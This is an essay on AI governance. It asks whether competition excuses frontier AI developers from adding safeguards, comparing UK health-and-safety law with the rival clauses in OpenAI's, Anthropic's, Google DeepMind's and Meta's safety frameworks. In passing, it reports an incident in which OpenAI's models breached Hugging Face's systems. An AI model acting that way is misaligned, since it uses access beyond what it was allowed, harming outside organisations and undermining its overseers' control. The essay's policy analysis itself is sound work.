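# Do competition and rivals' releases excuse AI developers from adding safeguards?

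## The test of reasonable practicability and four arguments from competition

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Their models write software and answer scientific questions, and some of the same abilities would help someone trying to build a weapon or break into a network. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from a model.

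A developer can run a filter that detects requests for help with biological or chemical weapons and blocks the answer, but filters also turn away some innocent customers. It can protect the model's weights, the numbers the model acquires in training, to stop people from copying them and running the model on their own machines without a filter. This security slows researchers down. A developer can also delay a finished model for weeks or months while testers look for dangerous behaviour, but the delay gives rivals time to catch up.

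A developer may therefore say that it cannot afford a safeguard in a competitive market, or that the safeguard would achieve little while rivals ship unprotected models. Whether these are good reasons depends on how much safety anyone can demand of the developer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that frontier AI has no agreed standard on this, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough (and some of their published policies contain clauses about rivals). Older industries have faced the same question for much longer. British law applies a general test that covers ladders as well as chemical plants.

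### The duty and the burden of proof

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is the main British statute on workplace safety. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure its employees' health, safety and welfare at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 requires every employer, subject to the same limit, to conduct its undertaking so that it does not expose people it does not employ to risks to their health or safety. Section 3 is more relevant to AI, since the victims of a misused model would mostly be people its developer does not employ.

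The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, calls the person or firm under such a duty a dutyholder, defined as whoever creates the risk. Lawyers shorten the standard to SFAIRP ("so far as is reasonably practicable"), and risk specialists prefer ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). HSE treats the two as the same test in its principles for inspectors. The test is stricter than a duty to take reasonable care but less strict than a duty to do whatever is "practicable". HSE's *Proving the offence* explains that "practicable" alone requires a firm to do what current knowledge makes possible, whatever the cost.

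Breach of either section is a crime even if nobody is hurt. Under *R v Chargot* (2008), a House of Lords case, the prosecution need only prove a risk of injury arising from a state of affairs at work, according to Inner Temple Library's note on the case. The employer must then show that it did all that was reasonably practicable. Section 40 of the Act expressly places this burden on the accused, who must meet it on the balance of probabilities.

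Defendants have attacked this arrangement as unfair. In *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), a nursing-home company awaited trial after scalding bathwater fatally burned a resident. Its counsel argued that the prosecution should have to prove what was reasonably practicable, as it proves everything else. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal because the House of Lords had already approved *R v Davies*, an earlier decision on the same point. The reasons in *Davies* apply fairly well to AI. A firm knows what more it could have done, and in complicated cases it may be the only party with the relevant expertise. Under this scheme, a developer that blamed its rivals for a missing safeguard would need evidence about those rivals, and could not simply raise the point and leave the prosecution to disprove it.

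### Edwards v National Coal Board

The Act does not define "reasonably practicable". Lawyers take its meaning from the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a coal-mining death.

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when part of its side fell and killed him. The rock had a hidden defect, and that stretch of road had no artificial support. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, and the owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. To prove this, the Board argued that the sides had looked strong and firm, and that if it had to support this road, it would have to support every road in every mine, which would cost far too much.

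The court ruled against the Board. It held that the Board had to inspect its roads to find out which needed support and deal with those, and it did not accept that the only choice was between supporting all the roads and supporting none. According to CASCAIDr's 2017 case note on *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this road, although more than half of the existing roads already had supports.

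Lawyers still quote Lord Justice Asquith's account of the test. The owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner is excused only if the two are grossly disproportionate, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Asquith added that the owner must do this weighing before the accident. Lord Justice Tucker observed that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

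The Board made the sacrifice look enormous by pricing the most sweeping version of the measure, a mistake that is easy to repeat. HSE warns its inspectors that a control too costly for a whole system may still be reasonable where the risk is high or the cost is low. An AI developer could not justify omitting a weapons filter by pricing one that examines every request in depth if a cheaper filter could cover the few subjects that matter.

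Stephen Gilles's *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* (2002) describes two cases that illustrate the balance better than the formula does. In *McCarthy v Coldair* (1951), an electrician repairing wiring in another company's factory fell when a ten-foot ladder slipped, and he sued that company. Lord Justice Denning thought it disproportionate to post a man at the foot of every ladder, however short. But this ladder stood on a semi-glazed floor, where it might easily slip, so the company should have posted a man or braced the ladder with something heavy. In *Latimer v AEC*, a negligence claim that reached the House of Lords in 1953, a flood had left an oily film on the floor of a factory with four thousand workers. The company spread all the sawdust it had, about three tons, and opened for the night shift. A man slipped in an untreated area and crushed his ankle.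 The trial judge thought the company should have closed at least part of the works, but the Court of Appeal held that the risk did not justify so drastic a step. One of the judges added that a great enough danger, such as a fire, would have obliged the company to shut. Delaying an AI release for testing is an expensive precaution, like closing the factory, and on this reasoning a firm may decline it when the danger is modest but must accept it when the danger is grave.

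### The chemical plant and the disproportion factor

HSE expresses the threshold for gross disproportion as a disproportion factor, the number of times by which a measure's cost may exceed its benefit before a firm can rule it out. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* illustrates this with an imaginary chemical plant.

An explosion at the plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Analysts put its frequency at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The checklist values each kind of harm in 2003 prices: £1,336,800 for a death, £207,200 for a permanent injury, £20,500 for a serious one and £300 for a slight one. Multiplying the number of victims by the value, the yearly frequency and the 25 years gives £6,684 for the deaths, £2,072 for the permanent injuries, £512 for the serious injuries and £15 for the slight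 ones. Eliminating the risk is therefore worth about £9,283 over the life of the plant, without discounting or inflation.

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the company would spend up to £9,283, but here it has to go further. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely for this plant, and a factor of 10 makes it potentially reasonable to spend about £93,000. A company that wants to use a smaller factor has to justify it.

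The sum is surprisingly small for an explosion that kills 20 people because the explosion is so unlikely. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people as "obviously proportionate", but gives no likelihood for the explosion. At the checklist's value for a death, and counting deaths only, a factor of 10 would justify the £1 million only if the chance of the explosion over the plant's life were above roughly 1 in 2,000. At the imaginary plant, the chance is 1 in 4,000. Whether the spending is justified therefore depends on the probability of the accident, and nobody has a long accident record from which to estimate that probability for a catastrophe caused by an AI model.

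Under the checklist, if the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost above the ceiling but less than three times it is no compelling reason to leave the measure out, unless the firm has already assumed the worst case. For the plant, that would raise the cost at which the firm could safely refuse the measure from £93,000 to about £280,000. HSE also sets what a firm may count as sacrifice. The firm may include installation, operation, training and lost production, but if production is only deferred, it may count little more than the interest. The same rule would reduce the cost a developer could claim for a testing delay that only postponed sales, but not for one that lost customers permanently.

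HSE has no formula for the factor, and it concedes that no authoritative case establishes that it should rise with the risk. Some lawyers doubt that the disproportion has to be gross. Chris Elliott and Mike Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor writing in the trade magazine SHP, point out that the court in *Edwards* had too little evidence about risk and sacrifice to apply its own test. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), none of the Law Lords used the phrase "gross disproportion", and three preferred an older formula that required only disproportion. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a civil case about deafness caused by factory noise, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". *Factory fit*, in Solicitors Journal, also interprets *Baker* as requiring disproportion but not gross disproportion.

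This objection is serious, and it could lower the ceiling for the plant from £93,000 to closer to £9,283. But HSE still instructs its inspectors to look for gross disproportion, and even on the critics' view a firm has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice.

### Does the duty apply to frontier models?

HSE's statement on AI, which includes its plans for 2026/27, covers AI that affects workplace safety, AI in machinery and products for use at work, and AI relevant to the regulator's role of protecting people and places. Neither this statement nor an earlier version from December 2025 names a frontier model or an instance of HSE applying the duty to one. The leading judgments concern mines, factories and building work, so applying them to the release of a model is reasoning by analogy.

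The wording of section 3 might be broad enough to cover this. HSE describes the section's scope as so broad that it needs a separate policy on when to enforce it. But the Act deals with health and safety, so it would not cover a model that helped a fraudster empty bank accounts. A court would have to decide whether a criminal's use of a model months after its release is a risk from the way the developer conducts its business. The Act is also British law, and many of the leading developers are American companies.

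The analogy still has supporters. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), recommends borrowing risk assessment from safety engineering. It notes that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity looks infinite, and suggests that ALARP eases this problem. But ALARP seems to help only once someone has put a finite value on the loss. If the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of any safeguard that makes it less likely, and no cost could be disproportionate.

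### Four arguments from competition

With the test in this form, it is easier to see what a developer is claiming when it points to its competitors. The developer may leave a safeguard out only if

cost of the safeguard > disproportion factor × (risk without it − risk with it)

where both risks are in money, as at the chemical plant. Take a measure that would cost the plant £50,000 and remove the explosion risk completely. The ceiling is £93,000, so the company has to install it. Each of the four arguments below attacks a different part of that result. The AI examples are hypothetical.

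The affordability argument concerns the sacrifice. A developer says that properly protecting its weights would use up money it needs for the next model, and that it would lose its place in the market. Part of this may be a legitimate claim about sacrifice, because security does slow work down. The rest is about the firm's means, and HSE does not allow ability to pay as a factor. A plant owner with only £30,000 in the bank must still fund a £50,000 measure if the ceiling is £93,000.

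In the futility argument, the cost of a safeguard stays the same but the risk reduction is smaller. Suppose a developer drops its weapons filter because a rival's model, free to download, answers the same questions. If nine tenths of the harm would happen anyway, the benefit at the plant's figures falls from £9,283 to £928, and the ceiling falls to £9,283. The £50,000 measure is no longer required, but a £5,000 measure still is. People who make this argument tend to overlook that a safeguard that has lost most of its effect may still be worth having if it is cheap.

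According to the backfire argument, a safeguard would increase total risk. A developer refuses to delay its model for three months of testing because a less careful company would take the lead and leave the world in more danger. Suppose the plant's £50,000 measure drove production to another site with the same potential casualties and twice the frequency of explosions. It would remove £9,283 of risk and add about £18,567. No disproportion factor could justify the measure, because multiplying a negative benefit only makes it more negative. Backfire is therefore the most powerful of the four arguments if it is true, but it needs a good deal of evidence that the rival would move ahead, that the rival is more dangerous, and that the difference outweighs what the tests would have caught.

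The backfire argument is easy to confuse with the affordability argument because both begin with a developer losing its lead. The affordability argument is about the company's loss of revenue or position, while the backfire argument is about extra risk to the public. Evidence that a developer would lose customers therefore does not show that anyone would be less safe.

In the argument from custom, a developer says that no comparable firm holds its models back for outside testing, so nobody can expect it to do so. This compares the developer with other firms instead of weighing the risk against the cost of reducing it. *Edwards* is a difficult precedent for this argument, because the Coal Board had supports in more than half of its roads and still lost, since nobody had considered the road where Edwards died.

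## What AI developers' safety frameworks say about rivals

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Developers write these policies and can rewrite them, so a clause about rivals has none of the force of a statutory defence. The clauses are still good evidence of how developers reason about competitors, because they describe in general terms when a competitor's conduct would change the developer's own.

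### OpenAI's clause and its four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each area, OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and the more severe Critical. A model is High in biology if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It is Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

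The framework's section on marginal risk contains an exception. Another developer might produce a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, which could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
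- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to validate that claim.

In this exception, OpenAI makes the futility argument. It does not mention the cost of safeguards or the loss of customers, or claim that restraint would make the world more dangerous.

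The standard of proof is fairly high, so OpenAI could not rely on a rumour about a competitor. OpenAI's announcement of the policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), refers only to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, while the framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it. Outsiders can test a released model, but it would be much harder to confirm what unreleased models a rival has and how well it guards them.

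The condition about overall risk is vaguer, because OpenAI does not define a meaningful increase. Suppose a weapons filter would prevent an average of 100 deaths a year, but a rival's unprotected model means that 90 of them would happen anyway. Dropping the filter would then lead to ten more deaths a year. Using the value for a death in HSE's chemical plant example, preventing them is worth about £13.4 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to keep any filter that cost less than about £134 million a year. OpenAI's clause does not compare the filter's cost with the deaths it prevents, so if OpenAI judged that ten deaths were not a meaningful increase, it could drop the filter even if the filter cost almost nothing.

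The requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has no filter, a developer with a poor one meets the requirement. Most of the protection would then have to come from the condition about overall risk.

OpenAI would also be judging its own evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Unlike a British employer, which has to prove its excuse to a court, OpenAI wouldn't have to prove its excuse to anyone, although a public acknowledgement would at least give outsiders something to challenge.

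Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. At issue was a line in OpenAI's announcement that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. On its own, the line makes the policy look looser than it is, because the next sentence gives the conditions for an adjustment.

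I worry more about a less conspicuous part of OpenAI's framework than about the clause that drew the criticism. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of how those companies protect them. OpenAI attaches none of the four conditions to this step, so a rival's careless release could lower the standard for sufficient safeguards without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it. The framework also doesn't specify how much weight the group may give this baseline risk.

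A rival cannot so easily change whether a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI measures High capability in biology against the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's recent release does not change the threshold. The release can only affect what OpenAI has to do once a model has crossed that threshold.

### Does the clause survive?

On 18 August 2026, after an incident in which its models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said its safety framework would change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. In its own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to "evolve" the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security. The post contains no replacement text and does not mention the clause about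 rivals.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Its link to the Preparedness Framework still led to the April 2025 announcement, so the clause seems to have been in force then. The clause's wording covers Critical models as well as High ones.

OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has no clause about rivals. If a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it until further measures have reduced the risk. OpenAI says that the two policies together describe its practices, so a reduction in safeguards under the older one would presumably still have to leave the risk acceptable under the newer one. But OpenAI has a good deal of discretion over what is acceptable.

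### Anthropic from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had one exception that concerned other developers, for an "extreme emergency". This meant something like a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would be useful for defence. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. This is a form of the backfire argument, but for circumstances that an ordinary commercial rival could hardly create.

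The October 2024 version replaced this with a much broader footnote, which covered any competing frontier developer rather than only a rogue state. If such a developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards. The justification was now that holding back would be futile, since Anthropic would add little to the risk, and no longer that it would backfire. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI six months later, it did not promise to stay safer than the rival.

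Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the new structure and explains the reason for it. The old policy required Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now says that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This applies the backfire argument to ordinary competition.

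Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic aspires to promote the industry recommendations by example and lobbying, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between Anthropic's own commitments and its recommendations for the industry depends on the danger. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, known as ASL-3. These include classifiers that screen requests and answers, access controls and security measures. Anthropic expects them to meet its recommendation for the industry. For models that could replace the few experts able to design new weapons, it recommends protection that would defeat even well-resourced attackers, which probably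 means security at about level SL4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threats.

The gap is even wider for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that such models would not make even users backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development and test its safeguards better, but it says that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

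As the risk grows, the unconditional promise falls further short of what Anthropic thinks necessary. This conflicts with the principle in *Edwards* that cost should have less weight the greater the risk. Anthropic's defence is that cost is not the main obstacle at the higher levels. Its post about the rewrite quotes RAND's view that SL5, the standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies (Anthropic, 2026). Under the 2023 policy, however, a developer without adequate safeguards should not train or deploy the model.

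In the same post, Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place unilaterally and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". A competitor of similar size that used the affordability argument at the lower levels would need to explain why it could not do the same.

### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Anthropic's policy still includes the futility argument, but now pairs it with a reporting procedure. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report describing the dangers of its models and explaining whether, and why, the benefits justify them. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

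Extra duties apply if Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis. Anthropic defines this as an argument that its systems are less of a problem given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The report must then cover four further matters:

- what Anthropic knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
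- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models available or of advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must approve it too. Anthropic does not define "a major role", even though the term determines whether this extra approval is needed.

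Anthropic's procedure is more demanding than OpenAI's clause in some respects, because Anthropic has to show its comparison with rivals and take the decision above the level of the chief executive. But the policy requires outside review only for reports that cover the most capable models and leave out significant information, or when the Trust asks for it. Nor does Anthropic promise in this procedure to remain more protective than the rival it points to. However badly a rival behaves, the minimum is still what Anthropic's own unconditional plans contain, which for chemical and biological weapons means the ASL-3 protections.

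Anthropic's report differs more deeply from the British test in what has to be justified. The test in the report is whether a model's benefits justify its risks, whereas reasonable practicability applies to each additional measure. A developer whose model cures diseases might easily pass the first test but fail the second by leaving out a cheap filter that would have reduced the risk.

### Three situations in which competitors matter

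Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added an appendix of commitments related to competitors, which remains in version 3.4. The appendix describes three situations, two of which concern only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

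If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and will delay its own models as needed until it does.

The remaining situation could arise at any time. If a competitor adopts a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime. Here a rival's practice is a reason to do more, which is the reverse of the custom argument.

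None of these covers the case people worry about most, in which a rival with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic has not committed to delay in that case. It says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the appendix, a possibility it made explicit in version 3.1 in April 2026.

The two companies also set opposite burdens of proof. OpenAI needs evidence about a rival to relax its normal safeguards, whereas Anthropic follows its own plans unless it has evidence about its rivals that binds it to the higher standard. If neither company can find out what its competitors are doing, OpenAI must therefore keep its normal safeguards, while Anthropic doesn't have to meet its higher standard. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation applies. OpenAI's clause is thus closer in form to the British burden of proof, although Anthropic's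 fixed minimum is a stronger commitment than a promise to do better than the worst competitor.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind made the futility argument more broadly in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that certain mitigations lose much of their value to society unless developers apply them widely, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The clause included no standard of proof, no duty to announce a change and no minimum level of protection. It is the easiest of the clauses described here for a developer to invoke and the hardest for an outsider to enforce.

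Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, built the comparison with rivals into its definition of risk. A model reached the most serious level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading, a model would not qualify, however dangerous it was, if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. A company using this definition would never need to invoke an exception for a rival's release, because a rival's model that offered the same help would already have kept the company's own model below the threshold.

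OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which capabilities to track, including that the harm must be "net new". But OpenAI compares the harm with what people could do without frontier AI, for example with the tools of 2021. This is a much better baseline for the purpose, since competitors cannot change it by releasing models.

### The dispute over the pause commitment

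The main objection to Anthropic's rewrite is that the company dropped its promise to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, but those circumstances now depend largely on what its competitors are doing.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who had worked with the AI evaluation non-profit METR to develop the idea of such policies, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He explained the changes by reviewing which of the original goals the first policy had achieved. One goal was to make developers work urgently on reducing risk. If a company had declared that training a model with certain capabilities was unsafe without certain protections, it would have a strong reason to get those protections ready.

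On this view, the commitment to pause was a means of getting safeguards built, and there is some evidence that it worked. Anthropic says it developed more accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3. This supports Karnofsky's account of the policy's purpose, but it is also a reason to regret the change. If a firm commitment produced good safeguards at a reasonable cost, a softer one may produce fewer. Anthropic hopes its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals against which it will grade itself, will create similar pressure, though it says the goals are not hard commitments.

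In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund value Anthropic's Roadmap and Risk Reports for their transparency, but note that both still rely largely on the company's own reporting. They fear that other developers will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they still prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep. They think the net effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how its competitors respond.

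How much the rewrite gave up depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise. If Anthropic would have broken it, the rewrite lost little and gave outsiders a more accurate picture of what to expect. If Anthropic would have kept it, the rewrite removed a real constraint just as it was about to become hard to keep. Outsiders cannot know which is true, but a company's prediction that it would break a promise that was hard to keep is a poor reason to release it from that promise.

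The strategy behind Anthropic's policy is a "race to the top", in which the company hopes its example will lead others to adopt responsible practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that by racing to build more powerful AI, Anthropic also encourages the others to race. If even the best practices are badly inadequate, as he believes, spreading them does not justify encouraging that race. He adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits a company can set such an example from second place. This weakens the claim that a developer that slows down must permanently lose its influence, though one that fell far behind still might.

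### Has anyone invoked a clause?

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause to lower its safeguards. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer pauses while less careful ones continue, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's clause would require it to announce such a move, and its August post about changes to its safeguards describes only changes that make them stricter.

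This is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. OpenAI can take rivals into account in its ordinary assessment without announcing it, and a developer that defines danger by comparison with existing models has nothing to announce. Anthropic's 2024 footnote would have let it lower its safeguards only if a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to. Anthropic no longer needed the footnote once it had rewritten the policy. The rewrite relaxed the general commitment in advance, because Anthropic thought such a situation likely enough to prepare for.

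Both companies also held back in 2026 when their clauses on competitors did not obviously require it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), said that this put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. Without knowing this, OpenAI could hardly have met the first condition of its own clause, which is to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are worse.

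## Why a firm's finances and its rivals' habits do not lower the UK standard

OpenAI's competitive disadvantage was presumably real, since its rivals could keep training while it stopped. But not every real loss counts as a cost under the British test, and some of the losses that matter most in a race between companies seem not to count. Rivals' safety practices do carry some weight, though usually less than a developer would like.

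### Ability to pay

When HSE inspectors assess the cost of a measure, they are not allowed to consider whether the firm can afford it or whether a particular project would remain financially viable. HSE says it must give firms "a level playing field", so it cannot adjust its judgement to a firm's size or financial position.

If the standard depended on a firm's finances, a workshop that could not afford a £20,000 guard for a dangerous press could run it without one and charge less than a competitor that had bought the guard for the same press. The poorer workshop's workers would be in more danger, and its competitor would have a reason to claim that it could not afford safeguards either. A developer that says it cannot match its rivals' prices if it pays for a weapons filter is asking for the same advantage.

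The rule also means that a developer worth a trillion dollars does not have to buy a safeguard just because it can easily afford it. It has to do more than a start-up only if its models create more risk or if it can reduce the risk more cheaply.

HSE's reason is weaker in an international market. HSE can hold only the firms it regulates to the same standard, and a developer in London competes with companies in California and China. The rule may put a careful firm at a disadvantage against those companies. Parliament might respond by changing the law or seeking agreement with other countries, but the firm's finances are still not part of the cost of a filter.

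The exclusion is HSE's reading of case law, and HSE accepts that the courts have the last word. In its guide to cost-benefit analysis, HSE acknowledges that it has no authoritative guidance from the courts on which factors make a cost grossly disproportionate. This may be because juries often decide the matter. In a prosecution of the retailer B&Q over forklift trucks, the judge told the jurors that reasonable practicability was a question for them, according to vLex's *R v B&Q Plc*. A jury gives no reasons, so later defendants cannot learn from its verdict what counts as a cost.

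The nearest thing to a ruling on this is the Court of Appeal's *R v F Howe and Son (Engineers) Ltd* (1998). Howe was an engineering company with twelve employees and a yearly profit of about £27,000. Giles Smith, who was 20, was cleaning its factory with a second-hand electric vacuum machine when a damaged cable made it live and killed him. A device that should have cut the power did not work, and nobody at the company had checked it for more than a year, even by pressing its test button. According to The Independent's *Friday Law report* (1998), Mr Justice Scott Baker said the standard of care was the same whatever a company's size or financial strength. A small firm without its own safety experts could get help, if necessary from HSE.

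This supports HSE's position, but the company had pleaded guilty and was appealing only against its fine. The precaution was also just pressing a button, which costs nothing, so the judges did not have to decide whether a firm could omit a precaution that would ruin it.

HSE's reading is probably right, though a developer's lawyer could cite *Marshall v Gotham* (1954) against it. In that case, a mine owner escaped liability for a fatal roof fall. Lord Reid said that a firm must take a practicable precaution unless "in the whole circumstances that would be unreasonable", a passage quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011). Fierce competition is arguably one of those circumstances. But Lord Reid did not rely on the owner's finances. He relied on the rarity of the danger, the trouble and expense of the precautions, the limited protection they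 offered and the false sense of security they might create. No senior court has yet decided the hardest case for HSE's reading.

Australia has a similar test, with gross disproportion written into its model safety statute. Safe Work Australia's *Interpretive Guideline—Model Work Health and Safety Act* puts cost last, after the extent of the risk and the available ways of reducing it. Although the test is what a reasonable person "in the duty-holder's position" would do, HIA, a housing industry trade association, tells its members that they must judge gross disproportion regardless of their capacity to pay. According to Mondaq's *What is reasonably practicable according to Safe Work Australia*, the regulator's guide adds that a business that can't afford the appropriate control should stop the activity.

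HSE's principles are less blunt, but they lead to the same result. A firm that must take a measure but cannot pay for it cannot lawfully carry on as before. An AI developer in that position could stay in business, for example by keeping the new model off the market and continuing to sell an older one that needs less protection.

### Which losses count as costs

Suppose a developer has a model almost ready for release and is considering a system that screens every request for help with weapons. Building and testing the system would delay the release by two months. It would also slow the model's answers, and some customers would move to a rival. The table applies HSE's cost-benefit checklist and wider principles to these losses.

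| Loss | Does it count? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the system, and training staff | Yes | Installation, operation, training and maintenance are costs |
| Slower answers and extra computing | Yes | Firms may count continuing production losses |
| Sales that the delay only postpones | In small part | Deferred production counts mainly as interest |
| Sales that the delay destroys | Probably | A sacrifice is a cost the firm cannot recover |
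| Customers who leave permanently for a rival | Disputed | HSE has no express rule |
| Time wasted by innocent users whom the system refuses | No | Only the duty holder's own costs count |
| Features the safeguard does not need | No | HSE excludes "gold plating" |
| Less money to train the next model | No | HSE ignores ability to pay and project viability |

Excluding other people's losses suits AI poorly. A developer might object to strict screening because it would block some legitimate questions from doctors and biologists. Under the checklist, the developer could count the revenue it lost when these users cancelled their subscriptions, but not the value of the research they failed to do. If a refusal endangered a patient, HSE might treat that as a new risk, but research that was merely slower would not count. A policymaker designing a test for AI would have good reason to depart from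 HSE on this point.

The developer must also subtract any savings, such as staff time it no longer spends investigating misuse. It may count only costs that relate to safety, so if the same system also helped it sell the model to banks, it could not weigh the system's full cost against the weapons risk.

Where a plant's life depends on its hours of operation rather than on calendar time, HSE lets a company claim little more than interest for delayed production. HSE's example is an oil or gas field, where the oil stays in the ground while engineers work on the platform and the company can sell it later.

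An AI model is usually less like an oil field, because newer models eventually make it obsolete whether or not it was released on time. A two-month delay may therefore shorten its selling life by two months. Suppose a model would earn £30 million a month for a year. If its successor is also delayed by two months and customers wait, the developer receives the £360 million two months late. At 3.5% a year, the lowest discount rate the checklist allows firms to use for future costs, the lost interest is £2.1 million. If the successor arrives on its original date, the developer loses two months of income, or £60 million. If 5% of its customers also leave for a rival, taking £1.5 million a month with them for three years, it loses another £54 million.

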